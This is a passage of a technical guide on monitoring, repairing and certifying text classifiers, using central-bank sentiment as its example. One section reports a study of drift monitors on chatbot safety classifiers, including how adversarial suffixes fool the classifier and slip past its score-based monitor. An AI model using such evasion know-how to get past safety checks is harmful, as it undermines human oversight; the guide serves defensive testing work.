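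The results of a rolling test should include the worst round as well as the average. If nine rounds score 82% and the one that contains a crisis scores 60%, the average is still almost 80%, but the classifier is least accurate when people are most likely to be reading its output.

Breaks also complicate the case for recent training data, because earlier economic conditions can return. Training data from 2010–2020 alone would contain many sentences about very low rates and few about rapid increases. For the inflation of 2022, sentences from the 1970s or 2005 might have been more useful than those from 2019. A team can check this in the matrix by grouping periods by whether rates were rising or falling, then testing whether a model trained on one period of rising rates does well on another.

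## Monitoring a classifier in use, repairing it and testing it again

A classifier continues to become outdated after its last test, and correct labels for new sentences may take months to arrive. Until then, a team can monitor only the texts, the encoder's vectors, and the classifier's predictions and probabilities, none of which require correct labels.

| What to watch | Example for central-bank sentences | What can go unnoticed |
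|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | Sentence length, languages, share of words absent from the training data | Familiar words with a new meaning |
| Embeddings (the sentence vectors) | Distance between the vectors of last year's sentences and this month's | Differences that the encoder ignores |
| Predicted label shares | Hawkish predictions rise from 20% to 25% | Errors that cancel out |
| Confidence | More sentences have a top probability below 0.7 | Errors made with high confidence |

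None of these signals measures accuracy. Holzinger and Colletti use the standard names for three kinds of change in the data: covariate drift is a change in the texts, label shift is a change in how common each label is, and concept drift is a change in the correct label for a given text. Covariate drift and large label shifts usually affect at least one row of the table, but concept drift may affect none because the words can stay the same.

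### A significant shift can be harmless

A two-sample test compares new data with a reference sample from a period when the team knew the classifier's accuracy. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for a single number per sentence, such as the top probability. If F(s) is the share of sentences with a score of s or less, the test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over s of |F_new(s) − F_ref(s)|

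If 30% of the reference sentences and 42% of the new ones have a top probability of 0.6 or less, D is at least 0.12. This is a clear shift, because with 1,000 independent sentences in each sample, chance produces a D above about 0.06 only 5% of the time. The equivalent test for predicted labels is the chi-squared test. If hawkish predictions rise from 200 in 1,000 to 250 in 1,000, the statistic is 7.2, which is above the 5% limit of 3.84.

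In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many such tests on image datasets altered with noise, adversarial changes or a different mix of classes. Tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best overall, which is convenient because a team already has those outputs. The result may not carry over fully to text.

Large samples make these tests too sensitive to be useful alone. With 100,000 sentences on each side, a D of 0.007 is significant, and the IMF's corpus has over 25 million sentences. Rabanser and colleagues point out that real data shift all the time, often without harm. For example, a new acronym changes the texts even if the classifier correctly labels every sentence containing it. It therefore makes sense to set the alarm at a value of D large enough to matter, rather than at a significance level.

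They also suggest a way to look for harm with only a few labels. The team trains a second classifier on half of the data to tell old sentences from new ones, then tests it on the other half. On 400 test sentences, an accuracy above about 55% means that the old and new sentences differ. Economists then label the sentences that the second classifier rates as most likely to be new, and the team tests the original classifier on them.

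In central-bank text, many of the least typical new sentences will name a new programme or governor. If the original classifier labels these sentences well, the most visible change is probably harmless. The result doesn't estimate overall accuracy, because the sentences aren't a representative sample, and it can't rule out concept drift.

### A monitor on four safety classifiers

A monitor that runs continuously has many chances to raise a false alarm, so the usual limit for a single test is too low. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, set the limit by simulation. The four classifiers in the study flag harmful requests to chatbots. Two are fine-tuned encoders, one of them a version of DeBERTa, and the other two are much larger language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

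Each test stream had 500 harmless requests followed by 300 of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests. The monitor calculated D between the latest 100 or 200 scores and the first 100 or 200 in the stream. Leong ran 50 streams with no change, recorded the largest D in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those 50 values.

In 86.8% of 800 runs, the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change set off no alarm. Every changed stream eventually set off an alarm, so the failures were all false alarms. With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of about 40 requests after the change. False alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% depending on the classifier.

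The detection delay depended on both the classifier and the type of change. Detecting a change to paraphrased requests took 28 requests with DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma. Detecting a change to requests with an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens chosen to fool DeBERTa, took 37 requests with DeBERTa and 28 with ShieldGemma. A team therefore can't rely on a delay measured on someone else's classifier.

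These changes were also easier to detect than ordinary drift. The stream went from harmless requests to mostly harmful ones, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would have set off the alarm. Leong acknowledges that the tests measure a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The "temporal" condition used public collections of jailbreak prompts (requests designed to get around a chatbot's rules) rather than text from a later period.

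The monitor rarely detected attacks that worked. Leong streamed 22 requests with suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa, and DeBERTa's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. We should expect this of any monitor that relies on the classifier's own scores, because a successful attack gives a harmful request the same low score as a harmless one.

Ordinary variety in the text causes the opposite problem, false alarms. When the harmless requests came from several sources, including computer code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%. Similarly, a monitor for central-bank text may raise an alarm whenever the annual reports come out if its reference sample contains only policy decisions.

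Small, lasting changes are hard to detect with a KS monitor because each window contains only a few of the new texts. In a simulation, a new kind of request had to make up 20% of the stream before the monitor detected it at least 80% of the time. A cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations over time until they reach a limit, detected a share of 4%, but only after about 930 requests. It isn't yet a safe replacement because its false alarm rate on mixed harmless traffic was near 100% in one run of the experiment and 6.6% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

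### Correcting the share of each label

Some changes allow a correction without new labels. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of hawkish sentences hawkish (true positives) and also labels 10% of all other sentences hawkish (false positives). If the true share of hawkish sentences is π, the predicted share is

0.80π + 0.10(1 − π)

When the classifier labels 31% of new sentences hawkish, solving for π gives

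π = (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30

The raw count is almost right only because the true share is 30%. If the true share were 10%, for example, the predicted share would be 17%.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, generalise this to any number of labels. If C is a table of how often the classifier gives label i to a sentence whose correct label is j, then

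predicted shares = C × true shares

and inverting C gives the true shares. The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, provided that it distinguishes the labels well enough for C to have an inverse. Every label in the new data must also appear in the data used to estimate C. The same calculation shows how to retrain for the new mix. If the hawkish share has risen from 10% to 30%, each hawkish training sentence should count three times as much, and each of the others 0.7/0.9, or 0.78 times as much.

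The correction requires that sentences with a given label look the same as before, so that the rates in C still hold. Suppose the true share of hawkish sentences is still 30%, but central banks have adopted new hawkish phrases and the classifier now recognises only 60% of hawkish sentences. It labels 25% of all sentences hawkish, the correction changes this to 21%, and the team reports a fall when the true share has not changed. A change in the meaning of "hawkish" would cause the same kind of error. Lipton and colleagues note that this kind of correction is impossible without assumptions about how the data changed.

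The rates in C are also estimates. If the 80% was estimated from 50 hawkish sentences, its margin of error is 11 points, and the corrected share could range from 26% to 36% even if the false positive rate is exact.

### Reweighting that stops working without warning

Leong also tested a correction for individual predictions. It uses conformal prediction, in which the classifier returns a set of labels. The team chooses a probability threshold so that the sets contain the correct label for about 90% of a labelled calibration sample, and the classifier abstains unless the set has exactly one label. The 90% should carry over to new texts only if they resemble the calibration sample. After a shift, the usual remedy is to give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new texts:

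w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Leong estimated these weights by training a logistic regression to tell old vectors from new ones, and kept each weight between 0.1 and 10. For DeBERTa, paraphrasing the requests lowered the share of sets that contained the correct label from 91% to 39.5%, and reweighting raised it to 78.5%.

For the other three classifiers, reweighting added between 0 and 10 points. With 768 to 4,096 numbers in each vector and only a few hundred examples, the regression could separate old texts from new ones perfectly. It therefore classed every calibration example as unlike the new texts, and all the weights fell to the minimum of 0.1, which has the same effect as not weighting at all.

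A common check can make this failure look like success. The effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw²

and a high value normally means that the result doesn't depend on a handful of examples. Here it was 300 out of 300 because all the weights were equal. A team that uses this method should therefore also count how many weights sit at the minimum.

Reducing each vector to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation, made the weights useful again. On the jailbreak prompts, the share of sets containing the correct label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Some of this improvement may come from sets that contain both possible labels, which always include the correct one but amount to abstentions. Leong did not measure how often this happened, and tested only one type of shift. All the calibration examples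 were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the labels changed along with the texts.

### What a labelled audit costs

All of these corrections rest on assumptions that only new labels can check. For an accuracy p and a margin of error e, a random audit needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

sentences. For an accuracy of 80% and a margin of 4 points, that is 384. If two economists each need two minutes per sentence, which is an invented figure, the audit takes about 26 hours of their time. If the sample has five sentences per document and a correlation of 0.1 within documents, it needs about 538 sentences for the same margin.

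The difference between two audits of 384 sentences each has a margin of error of 5.7 points, so a fall from 80% to 76% could easily be chance. A team can spread the work by labelling 96 sentences every quarter. Each quarter's result has a margin of 8 points, which is enough to detect a sudden, large drop, and four quarters combined have the same 4-point margin as a single audit of 384 sentences.

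The audit must draw at random from all new sentences. A sample of only those the classifier labelled with low probability would understate accuracy, because it gets more of them wrong, and would miss every confident error. Extra samples of uncertain or unusual sentences can help the team find problems, as long as they are kept out of the accuracy estimate.

Each batch should also contain some sentences from earlier audits, shuffled in with the rest. If the economists now label the old sentences differently, part of an apparent drop in the classifier's performance may come from a change in how they apply the definitions. The team can also use the new true positive and false positive rates from the audit to check and update the correction for label shares.

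### What each repair can and can't fix

An audit that finds a drop doesn't identify a repair. The right one depends on which test the classifier fails.

| Repair | Failure it addresses | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Rewordings found by search | Lower clean accuracy, and protection mainly against similar attacks |
| Masking names and topics | Reliance on words that go with a label by coincidence | Loss of useful evidence, worse calibration |
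| Augmentation (adding altered training texts) | Failed invariance or length tests | Wrong labels if an alteration changed the meaning |
| Retraining on recent labels | New phrases, new meanings, a new mix of labels | Labelling time, and possibly lower accuracy on old text or under attack |
| Continued pretraining on recent text | New vocabulary | Computing time, often for a small gain |

Augmentation depends on correct labels. Suppose a team adds attack outputs to the training set without checking them, and some replace "policy" with "credit" but keep the label hawkish. The classifier then learns to ignore a distinction that economists care about. The team should train only on rewordings that have passed the label check. It can also add pairs of sentences whose correct labels differ, such as the same sentence with "raise" and with "lower".

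Lengthening and shortening texts automatically can also do harm if the length bias is mild to begin with, as Baillargeon and Lamontagne found.

### What adversarial training costs

In adversarial training, each training step looks for an allowed rewording x̂ that changes the current prediction for x as much as possible. The step then adjusts the weights so that both versions get similar predictions. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, use the loss

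−log p(y | x) + β · KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x̂) )

The first part trains the classifier to label the original text correctly. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart, and β sets its weight.

They tested it on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, using two attacks that replace words with synonyms. One is a genetic search and the other, PWWS, ranks words by their effect on the prediction.

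| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Under genetic attack | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 89.2% | 40.1% | 19.4% |
| BERT, adversarial | 79.4% | 75.7% | 72.9% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 91.3% | 43.4% | 20.4% |
| RoBERTa, adversarial | 87.1% | 82.6% | 79.9% |

Adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under PWWS by more than 50 points but lowered its accuracy on unaltered text by almost 10. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the share of texts that come from attackers, a. If the attackers use PWWS, BERT's overall accuracy is 89.2 − 69.8a with ordinary training and 79.4 − 6.5a with adversarial training. Adversarial training is therefore more accurate when a is above about 15%. For RoBERTa, the threshold is about 7%.

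A spam filter could well be above those levels, and missed spam may do more harm than the accuracy figures reflect. Nobody wrote old annual reports to fool a classifier, so the same training would only add errors to an index built from them.

The description of the experiment includes only one list of synonyms, so the attacks probably used substitutes that were already in the classifier's training data. Protection against whole-sentence paraphrases could be much weaker.

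Dong and colleagues attribute part of the lost accuracy to forgetting. The altered texts look unlike the text the encoder learned from, so training on them moves its weights further from their pretrained values. To counter this, they add a term to the training objective that keeps the new sentence vectors informative about the original encoder's vectors. This raised BERT's clean accuracy by about 1 point and its accuracy under attack by 1 to 2 points, but most of the drop remained. The encoders they tested are older, but the IMF's two-stage fine-tuning on 840 sentences could have the same problem.

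### Masking the topic in medical abstracts

A classifier can also fail because it relies on the subject of a text when the label is about something else. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, studied this in a classifier that assigns up to 61 labels to medical articles, such as "randomised controlled trial", "cohort study" and "case report". These labels describe how researchers did a study, not which disease it concerns. The baseline classifier missed a trial of eye-surgery anaesthetics even though the article described it as "prospective" and "randomized", apparently because the classifier gave too much weight to words about anaesthetics and surgery.

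The data consist of 166,192 articles, of which 33,205 form the test set. Software alters an article by finding terms for drugs, body parts, disorders, genes, places and bodily functions and replacing them using a medical thesaurus. The mildest change uses a synonym, so "colorectal cancer" becomes "large intestine cancer". A stronger one uses a different concept of the same type, such as a bladder cancer. The most severe version also deletes, inserts or swaps random words. Ming and colleagues replaced 30%, 50% or all of the terms. Their main test used the most severe version with every term replaced.

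They compared the baseline with three ways of training. Masking replaces the medical terms in half of the training articles with a marker for the type of term, such as "disorder". Domain-adversarial training adds a second classifier that tries to predict an article's subject from its vector, and adjusts the encoder to make that prediction harder. Despite its name, this method doesn't train on texts altered to fool the classifier. The third method combines masking with domain-adversarial training.

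| Training | Clean F1 | F1 on altered articles | Attack success | Calibration error, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.4% | 0.157 |
| Masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.6% | 0.170 |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.3% | 0.154 |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.9% | 0.164 |

The F1 scores here pool all labels, so common labels count for more. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the predictions are right.

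Masking accounted for nearly all of the reduction in attack success. Adding it to domain-adversarial training lowered attack success from 25.3% to 19.9%, but masking alone gave 20.6%. The remaining difference of 0.6 or 0.7 points could come from chance differences between training runs, which the published confidence intervals don't cover. Domain-adversarial training gave the best calibration, while masking made calibration worse.

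"Attack success" is too strong a name for this measure, because the test did not search for the wording most likely to fool the classifier. The 19.9% figure is the average damage from a severe but untargeted change. The measure also counts only correct labels that disappear, so a classifier could score better simply by assigning more labels. Masking did make the classifier assign more labels on clean articles, where precision fell and recall rose. On altered articles, however, recall rose from 0.513 to 0.562 while precision hardly changed, so most of the improvement seems real.

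Ming and colleagues assume that the alterations keep the correct labels, but they don't report having people check a sample. Random deletion could remove the word "randomized", and some labels would then be lost because the text no longer contained the evidence for them.

The effects also differed by label. The F1 for randomised trials in humans fell by 0.192 in the baseline and by 0.101 with masking. Case reports stayed fragile under every kind of training, perhaps because a phrase such as "a 45-year-old man" is real evidence that an article describes one patient. The combined training also made the classifier miss a randomised trial on pigs, because the method treats animals as a subject to ignore even though one of the labels is for veterinary trials.

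Too much masking removed useful evidence. Masking terms in all the training articles gave an F1 of 0.661 on clean articles and 0.591 on altered ones, both lower than when only half the training articles were masked.

When training the IMF classifier for sentiment, a team could try masking the names of countries, banks and officials, but it would have to leave "inflation" and "tightening" unmasked. Masking programme names is riskier, because the acronym PEPP may be the only sign in a sentence that it is about bond purchases.

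### New labels and new text

Retraining on recent labels is the most direct repair for an outdated classifier, and the matrix of training and test periods estimates how much lost performance it can recover. It is also the only repair in the table that can teach the classifier a changed meaning, but only if the input contains enough context, such as the date or the previous sentence, to tell the old meaning from the new one.

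Continued pretraining uses recent text without labels, so it takes none of the economists' time. But it added at most about 3 points in the studies by Luu and colleagues and by Röttger and Pierrehumbert, less than recent labels did. It may still be worthwhile before a round of labelling if a new subject has brought many new terms. Continued pretraining changes the encoder, which makes the old classification layer unreliable, so the team has to fine-tune again afterwards.

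Audit sentences are a natural source of recent labels for retraining. But a team can't use the same sentences to measure the retrained classifier's accuracy, so it should decide in advance which ones to keep for testing.

### Whether robustness survives a change of data

Two studies from 2022 tested whether the benefits of adversarial training last when the data change. Omar and Mohaisen (2022), in *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining*, attacked three classifiers on three sets of tweets, labelled for irony, hate and offensive language. They then retrained the classifiers with attacked texts from the irony set and attacked them again on all three sets. The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack.

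| Tweets | Before adversarial retraining | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Irony, used for retraining | 12.7% | 78.4% |
| Hate | 13.4% | 21.7% |
| Offensive language | 8.0% | 16.7% |

The gain was about 66 points on the data used for retraining and less than 9 on the others. This is a strong reason not to assume that robustness carries over to other data, but it is weak evidence about change over time, because Omar and Mohaisen imitated drift by switching to a data set with a different kind of label. They don't report accuracy on unaltered hate or offensive tweets after the retraining, so the classifiers may have become worse at those tasks in general.

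*Quantifying the Performance of Adversarial Training on Language Models with Distribution Shifts*, a second study from 2022, used sentiment data and found that older kinds of network lost more of the benefit of adversarial training than BERT did.

*REPLICANT* (2026) followed malware detectors over three years and found that adversarial training gave little protection against drift. Updating the hardened detectors with newer samples raised attack success from near zero to about 20%, unless the update was designed to preserve robustness. Although these results come from malware rather than text, a team that retrains a hardened text classifier on recent labels has good reason to check for a similar loss of robustness.

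### Testing the repaired classifier

A repair for one failure can make another worse, so the team should repeat all three tests (rewording, length and time) after every repair.

| Accuracy on | Current classifier | After adversarial training | After adversarial training and recent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered sentences from the training years | 80% | 77% | 78% |
| Sentences under the attack used in training | 52% | 69% | 61% |
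| Sentences under a different attack | 50% | 56% | 52% |
| Sentences of up to 15 tokens | 76% | 70% | 72% |
| Sentences from the latest year | 73% | 71% | 78% |

Adversarial training gains 17 points against the familiar attack but only 6 against the other one, and it loses 6 points on short sentences. The loss is plausibly a side effect, because this training makes a classifier depend less on any single word, and in "Rates will rise" only one word gives the direction. Adding recent labels then restores performance on new text but removes much of the protection against attacks. A team that only needs an index should also test recent labels without adversarial training.

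At least one attack in the final test must be of a kind the classifier did not train on. If it trained on synonym swaps, the test could use paraphrases from a language model. A different random sample of synonym swaps isn't enough, because it mostly measures how well the classifier learned to handle them.

The team also has to run each attack again from the beginning against the repaired classifier. The texts that the old version misclassified came from a search guided by that version's probabilities. The repaired version may classify them all correctly and still fail on wordings that a new search would find quickly. The old texts remain useful as a quick first check. Any new flips need the same blind label check as before.

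The test over time should use sentences that are later than all the data used in the repair, including the labels used to choose thresholds and training settings. The team should choose between repairs on a validation set and use the newest sentences only once, for the final test.

The old and new classifiers should label the same sentences so that the team can use the paired margin. As in the first round, the team should set the largest acceptable loss on each test beforehand.

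A new version of the classifier also needs new monitoring settings. Its probabilities have a different distribution, so comparing them with the old reference sample would set off an alarm on the first day. The team needs to choose new probability thresholds, collect a new reference sample and re-estimate the true positive and false positive rates.

Replacing the classifier can make an index jump even when central banks' language has not changed. If the new version labels more sentences as hawkish than the old one did, policy will appear to tighten on the day of the switch. The cleanest solution is to run the new version on the whole archive. If that costs too much, the team can run both versions on the same one or two years of documents and publish the difference alongside the index.

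## What tests and proofs can guarantee

An attack that succeeds with a valid rewording proves that the classifier has a weakness. If the attack fails, the classifier may still have one, because the attack ran only one search, with one set of rules and one query limit.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how much an attack can miss. They trained a small network to label film-review sentences and hardened it against HotFlip, the gradient attack, which could replace up to three characters with those on neighbouring keys. The network's accuracy was 74.9% under HotFlip, but only 25.8% when they tried every permitted version of every sentence, up to 1,436,026 for a single sentence. In one case, changing only "seen" to "sern" caused an error that HotFlip had missed.

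With synonyms instead of typing errors, each sentence had at most 5,136 versions, and the two figures were much closer, at 76.8% and 74.6%. An attack is more likely to miss a version that fools the classifier when there are more versions to search.

Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certificate, which is a proof that no permitted version of a text changes the prediction, provides a lower limit:

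share of texts with a correct label and a certificate ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The two limits can be close together or far apart. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) calculates both for long film reviews. Robust accuracy was between 74.2% and 75.0% for a network trained to be easy to certify, and between 0.3% and 35.2% for one trained on randomly reworded reviews.

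### When a team can try every wording

If each word in a 20-word sentence can stay the same or change to one of eight synonyms, the sentence has 9²⁰ versions, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A classifier that labelled a million per second would need about 385,000 years to label them all. The film reviews that Jia and colleagues used had a median of 10³¹ versions.

Shorter lists make the task manageable. The earlier example sentence with eight replaceable words has 741 versions if at most two can change, and about 1.7 million if all eight can. At 1,000 versions per second, checking the smaller set takes less than a second and checking the larger one takes 28 minutes. A team with a synonym list approved by an economist can often run every version and learn the exact robust accuracy for that list, and should consider doing so before trying the methods below.

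### Ranges instead of single numbers

Interval bound propagation calculates a range for each number the network computes, wide enough to include the values that every permitted version of the text would produce. This avoids listing the versions.

In an example with invented numbers, a rewording can replace "restrictive" with "tight" or "limiting", and each word has a vector of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. A single neuron calculates 2x₁ − x₂, and a positive result means hawkish.

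| Word | x₁ | x₂ | 2x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| restrictive | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| tight | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| limiting | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Range | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 1.6 |

To find the lowest possible result, the method uses the bottom of the range where the weight is positive and the top where it is negative:

2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.3

This is above zero, so no permitted word can change the label. The next layer uses these ranges to calculate new ones, and so on up to the final scores.

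No actual word gives 0.3, which comes from combining the x₁ of "limiting" with the x₂ of "tight". This makes the method safe but pessimistic, so a missing certificate does not prove a weakness. If the neuron calculated 2x₁ − 2x₂ instead, the three words would give 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2, all hawkish, but the lower limit would be −0.2 and the method would issue no certificate.

The method is fast because it needs only two passes through the network, however many versions a text has. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 film reviews in 5 seconds, while their genetic attack on the same reviews took more than 3 hours.

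The drawback is that the ranges widen at every layer. Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of reviews for an ordinary convolutional network, a fairly shallow kind. They reached 74.2% by adding the worst-case loss, calculated from the ranges, to the training objective. This lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with depth. The method is therefore a poor fit for a deep encoder like the IMF's.

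### Hiding words at random

Another approach, a form of randomised smoothing, treats the classifier as a black box and changes how it makes predictions. Software makes many copies of a text, hides most of the words in each copy at random, and has the classifier label every copy. The most common label becomes the prediction.

*RobustMask* (2025) extends the idea to models that rank search results. It explains that hiding words helps because, if an attacker changes only a few words and the software hides most of the text, a copy will rarely show all the changed words. The proof relies on the stricter condition that a copy shows none of them.

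Suppose a text has n words, each copy shows k of them, and an attacker alters d. A copy that hides all d altered words is identical to the copy of the original with the same words hidden, so it gets the same label. The share of such copies is

C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. In the worst case, every other copy changes its label. If p is the share of copies that the classifier labels hawkish, hawkish is certain to keep its majority when

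p − [1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)] > 0.5

The table applies this to a 20-word sentence.

| Altered words | Copies that hide them all, 4 words visible | p must exceed | Copies that hide them all, 2 words visible | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0.700 | 90.0% | 0.600 |
| 2 | 63.2% | 0.868 | 80.5% | 0.695 |
| 3 | 49.1% | impossible | 71.6% | 0.784 |
| 4 | 37.6% | impossible | 63.2% | 0.868 |
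| 5 | 28.2% | impossible | 55.3% | 0.947 |

With four words visible in each copy, this bound can't certify the label against changes to three words, even if the classifier labels every copy hawkish, because more than half of the copies show at least one altered word.

Hiding more words allows larger certificates but makes each copy harder to classify. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that when RanMASK, a masking method from 2021, was used to classify news by topic, raising the share of hidden words from 40% to 90% increased the median certificate from one altered word to five and reduced accuracy from 96.2% to 91.1%. Accuracy would probably fall further for the sentiment of policy sentences, because most copies would hide the decisive word.

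### A tighter bound with a gap in it

The simple bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every copy showing an altered word was hawkish before and isn't afterwards. Some of those copies had another label from the start, so hawkish can't lose them. If β is the share of hawkish labels among the original's copies that show at least one of the positions to be altered, the condition becomes

p − β × [1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)] > 0.5

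RanMASK uses this tighter bound. However, β depends on which words the attacker alters, and both RanMASK and MaskPure use p as an approximation.

The approximation can produce a false certificate. Suppose the classifier labels 65% of all copies hawkish, but 95% of the copies that show "restrictive". If each copy shows four of the sentence's 20 words, each word appears in 20% of copies. Using 0.65 for β gives 0.65 − 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.52, which is above 0.5, so the method certifies the sentence against one altered word. The correct β for "restrictive" is 0.95, which gives 0.65 − 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.46, so replacing that word could change the label. The error is largest for the most important word, which is the one an attacker would choose.

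A team can avoid this by calculating, for each position, the share of copies that both hide the word there and get the label hawkish. If the lowest share is above 50%, the certificate for one altered word is sound. For two altered words, a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of positions to check.

### How many copies to run

A 20-word sentence with four visible words has only 4,845 possible copies, so a team can run them all and calculate every share exactly. A 43-word article has 123,410, and longer texts have far too many to run. The usual method therefore estimates p from a random sample and uses the lower end of a confidence interval in place of p.

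If 900 of 1,000 copies are hawkish, the lower 95% limit is about 0.883. This is above the required 0.868, so the sentence gets a certificate for two altered words. If 880 are hawkish, the limit is about 0.862 and the sentence gets no such certificate. With 10,000 copies, 88% hawkish would be enough.

Such a certificate can be wrong by chance, because it relies on random sampling. At the 95% level, a sentence that does not qualify has at most a 5% chance of being certified, so a team that tests 1,000 sentences should expect at most 50 false certificates.

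The certificate also applies only to the majority vote, not to the original classifier. To benefit from it, the IMF would have to replace its classifier with the vote, and running 1,000 copies of each of the 21 million sentences would take 21 billion runs.

Random masking also makes failed attacks harder to interpret. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a classifier trained on randomly masked text resisted attacks best when it used a single masked copy per prediction, and became more vulnerable with more copies. The apparent robustness came largely from noise that misled the attack's search. Attacks on a smoothed classifier should therefore use as many masked copies per prediction as the certificate does.

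### Random synonyms, insertions and deletions

In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) replace words with random related words instead of hiding them. Each word has a list of up to 100 possible replacements. If a word and its synonym have lists that overlap by a proportion q, swapping one for the other changes the share of any label by at most 1 − q. For several swaps, the limit is

1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R

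With three swaps and overlaps of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, the limit is 0.23, so a classifier with two labels needs p above 0.73. If two synonyms have identical lists, q is 1 and swapping them does not affect the vote, so a certificate can hold even when every word in a long review changes at once.

The length of the lists affects accuracy. For a convolutional network on film reviews, raising the maximum length from 20 words to 100 increased certified accuracy from 65.6% to 81.2% and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered text. Raising it to 1,000 lowered both figures to between 65% and 68%, because the random replacements then included many unrelated words.

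None of these certificates covers an added or missing word. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) covers both by deleting words at random. If the software deletes each word with a probability of 90% and an attacker inserts one word, the inserted word disappears in 90% of cases, leaving a random shortening of the original. If p is the share of the original's random shortenings that are labelled hawkish, the share for the altered text is at least 0.9p, which is a majority if p is above 0.556. By a similar calculation, a guarantee against a single replaced word requires p above 0.6.

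AdaptDel deletes a larger proportion of the words in longer texts, so that roughly the same number remains. This raised the average number of certified edits by more than 50% compared with fixed-rate methods, and accuracy on unaltered text fell by at most 2 points. The paper also reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Thirty orders of magnitude correspond to only four or five more edits, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 200 tokens, each extra edit multiplies the number of texts by several million.

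### Certified results so far

| Study | Model | Permitted changes | Certified result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Convolutional network | Any number of words, up to 8 synonyms each | 74.2% of film reviews | 5 seconds for 1,000 reviews |
| Ye and colleagues | BERT | Any number of words, listed synonyms | 87.35% of film reviews | Many runs per review |
| Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues | RoBERTa | Inserted, deleted or replaced words | Over 50% more edits than fixed-rate methods | 5,000 runs per text |
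| Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT* | GPT-3.5 | Replaced words | 1.58 words on average for film reviews, 3.51 for news | 1,000 runs per text |

The figures can't be ranked, because the studies allow different changes to the text. Even results on the same reviews are hard to compare. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports 76.45% certified accuracy on long film reviews, a lead of 7.2% over the next best method. Ye and colleagues had already reported 87.35%, so the two figures can't come from the same test. Results also vary by task. On Amazon reviews, Ye and colleagues' method reached only 24.92% certified accuracy, though interval bounds reached just 14.00%.

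The CluCERT figures need particular caution because they are not certificates in the strict sense, though they may still reflect better robustness. The method first uses a language model to remove less important words, then calculates the certificate for the shortened text. An attacker who edits the full text could change which words the model removes. The proof also requires that a hidden word has no influence on the copy, but CluCERT fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word. If an attacker changes "restrictive" to "punitive", CluCERT may fill the gap with a synonym of "punitive". Finally, the method discards copies outside the largest group of similar ones before counting votes, and the bound for random masking does not account for this selection.

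### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the types of change specified in its definition. None of these methods covers a press officer's rewrite of a whole sentence unless the new version differs by only a few words. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) tested a RanMASK news classifier against MAYA, an attack that rewrites phrases as well as replacing words. The classifier's accuracy fell to 19.8%.

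Detecting altered text is an alternative, but it comes with no proof. Tuck and Verma trained their detector on DeepWordBug's misspellings. It reached an F1 of 0.943 on other misspellings from DeepWordBug, but only 0.649 on BERT-Attack's word substitutions.

The synonym list may also be wrong for the field. Jia and colleagues found that treating all synonyms of synonyms as equivalent would put 19,122 of their 50,000 words in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They avoided this by allowing only direct neighbours of the original word. But a list from general word vectors can still allow "credit" as a substitute for "policy" and leave out valid substitutes. The certificate is then mathematically correct but covers the wrong set of rewordings.

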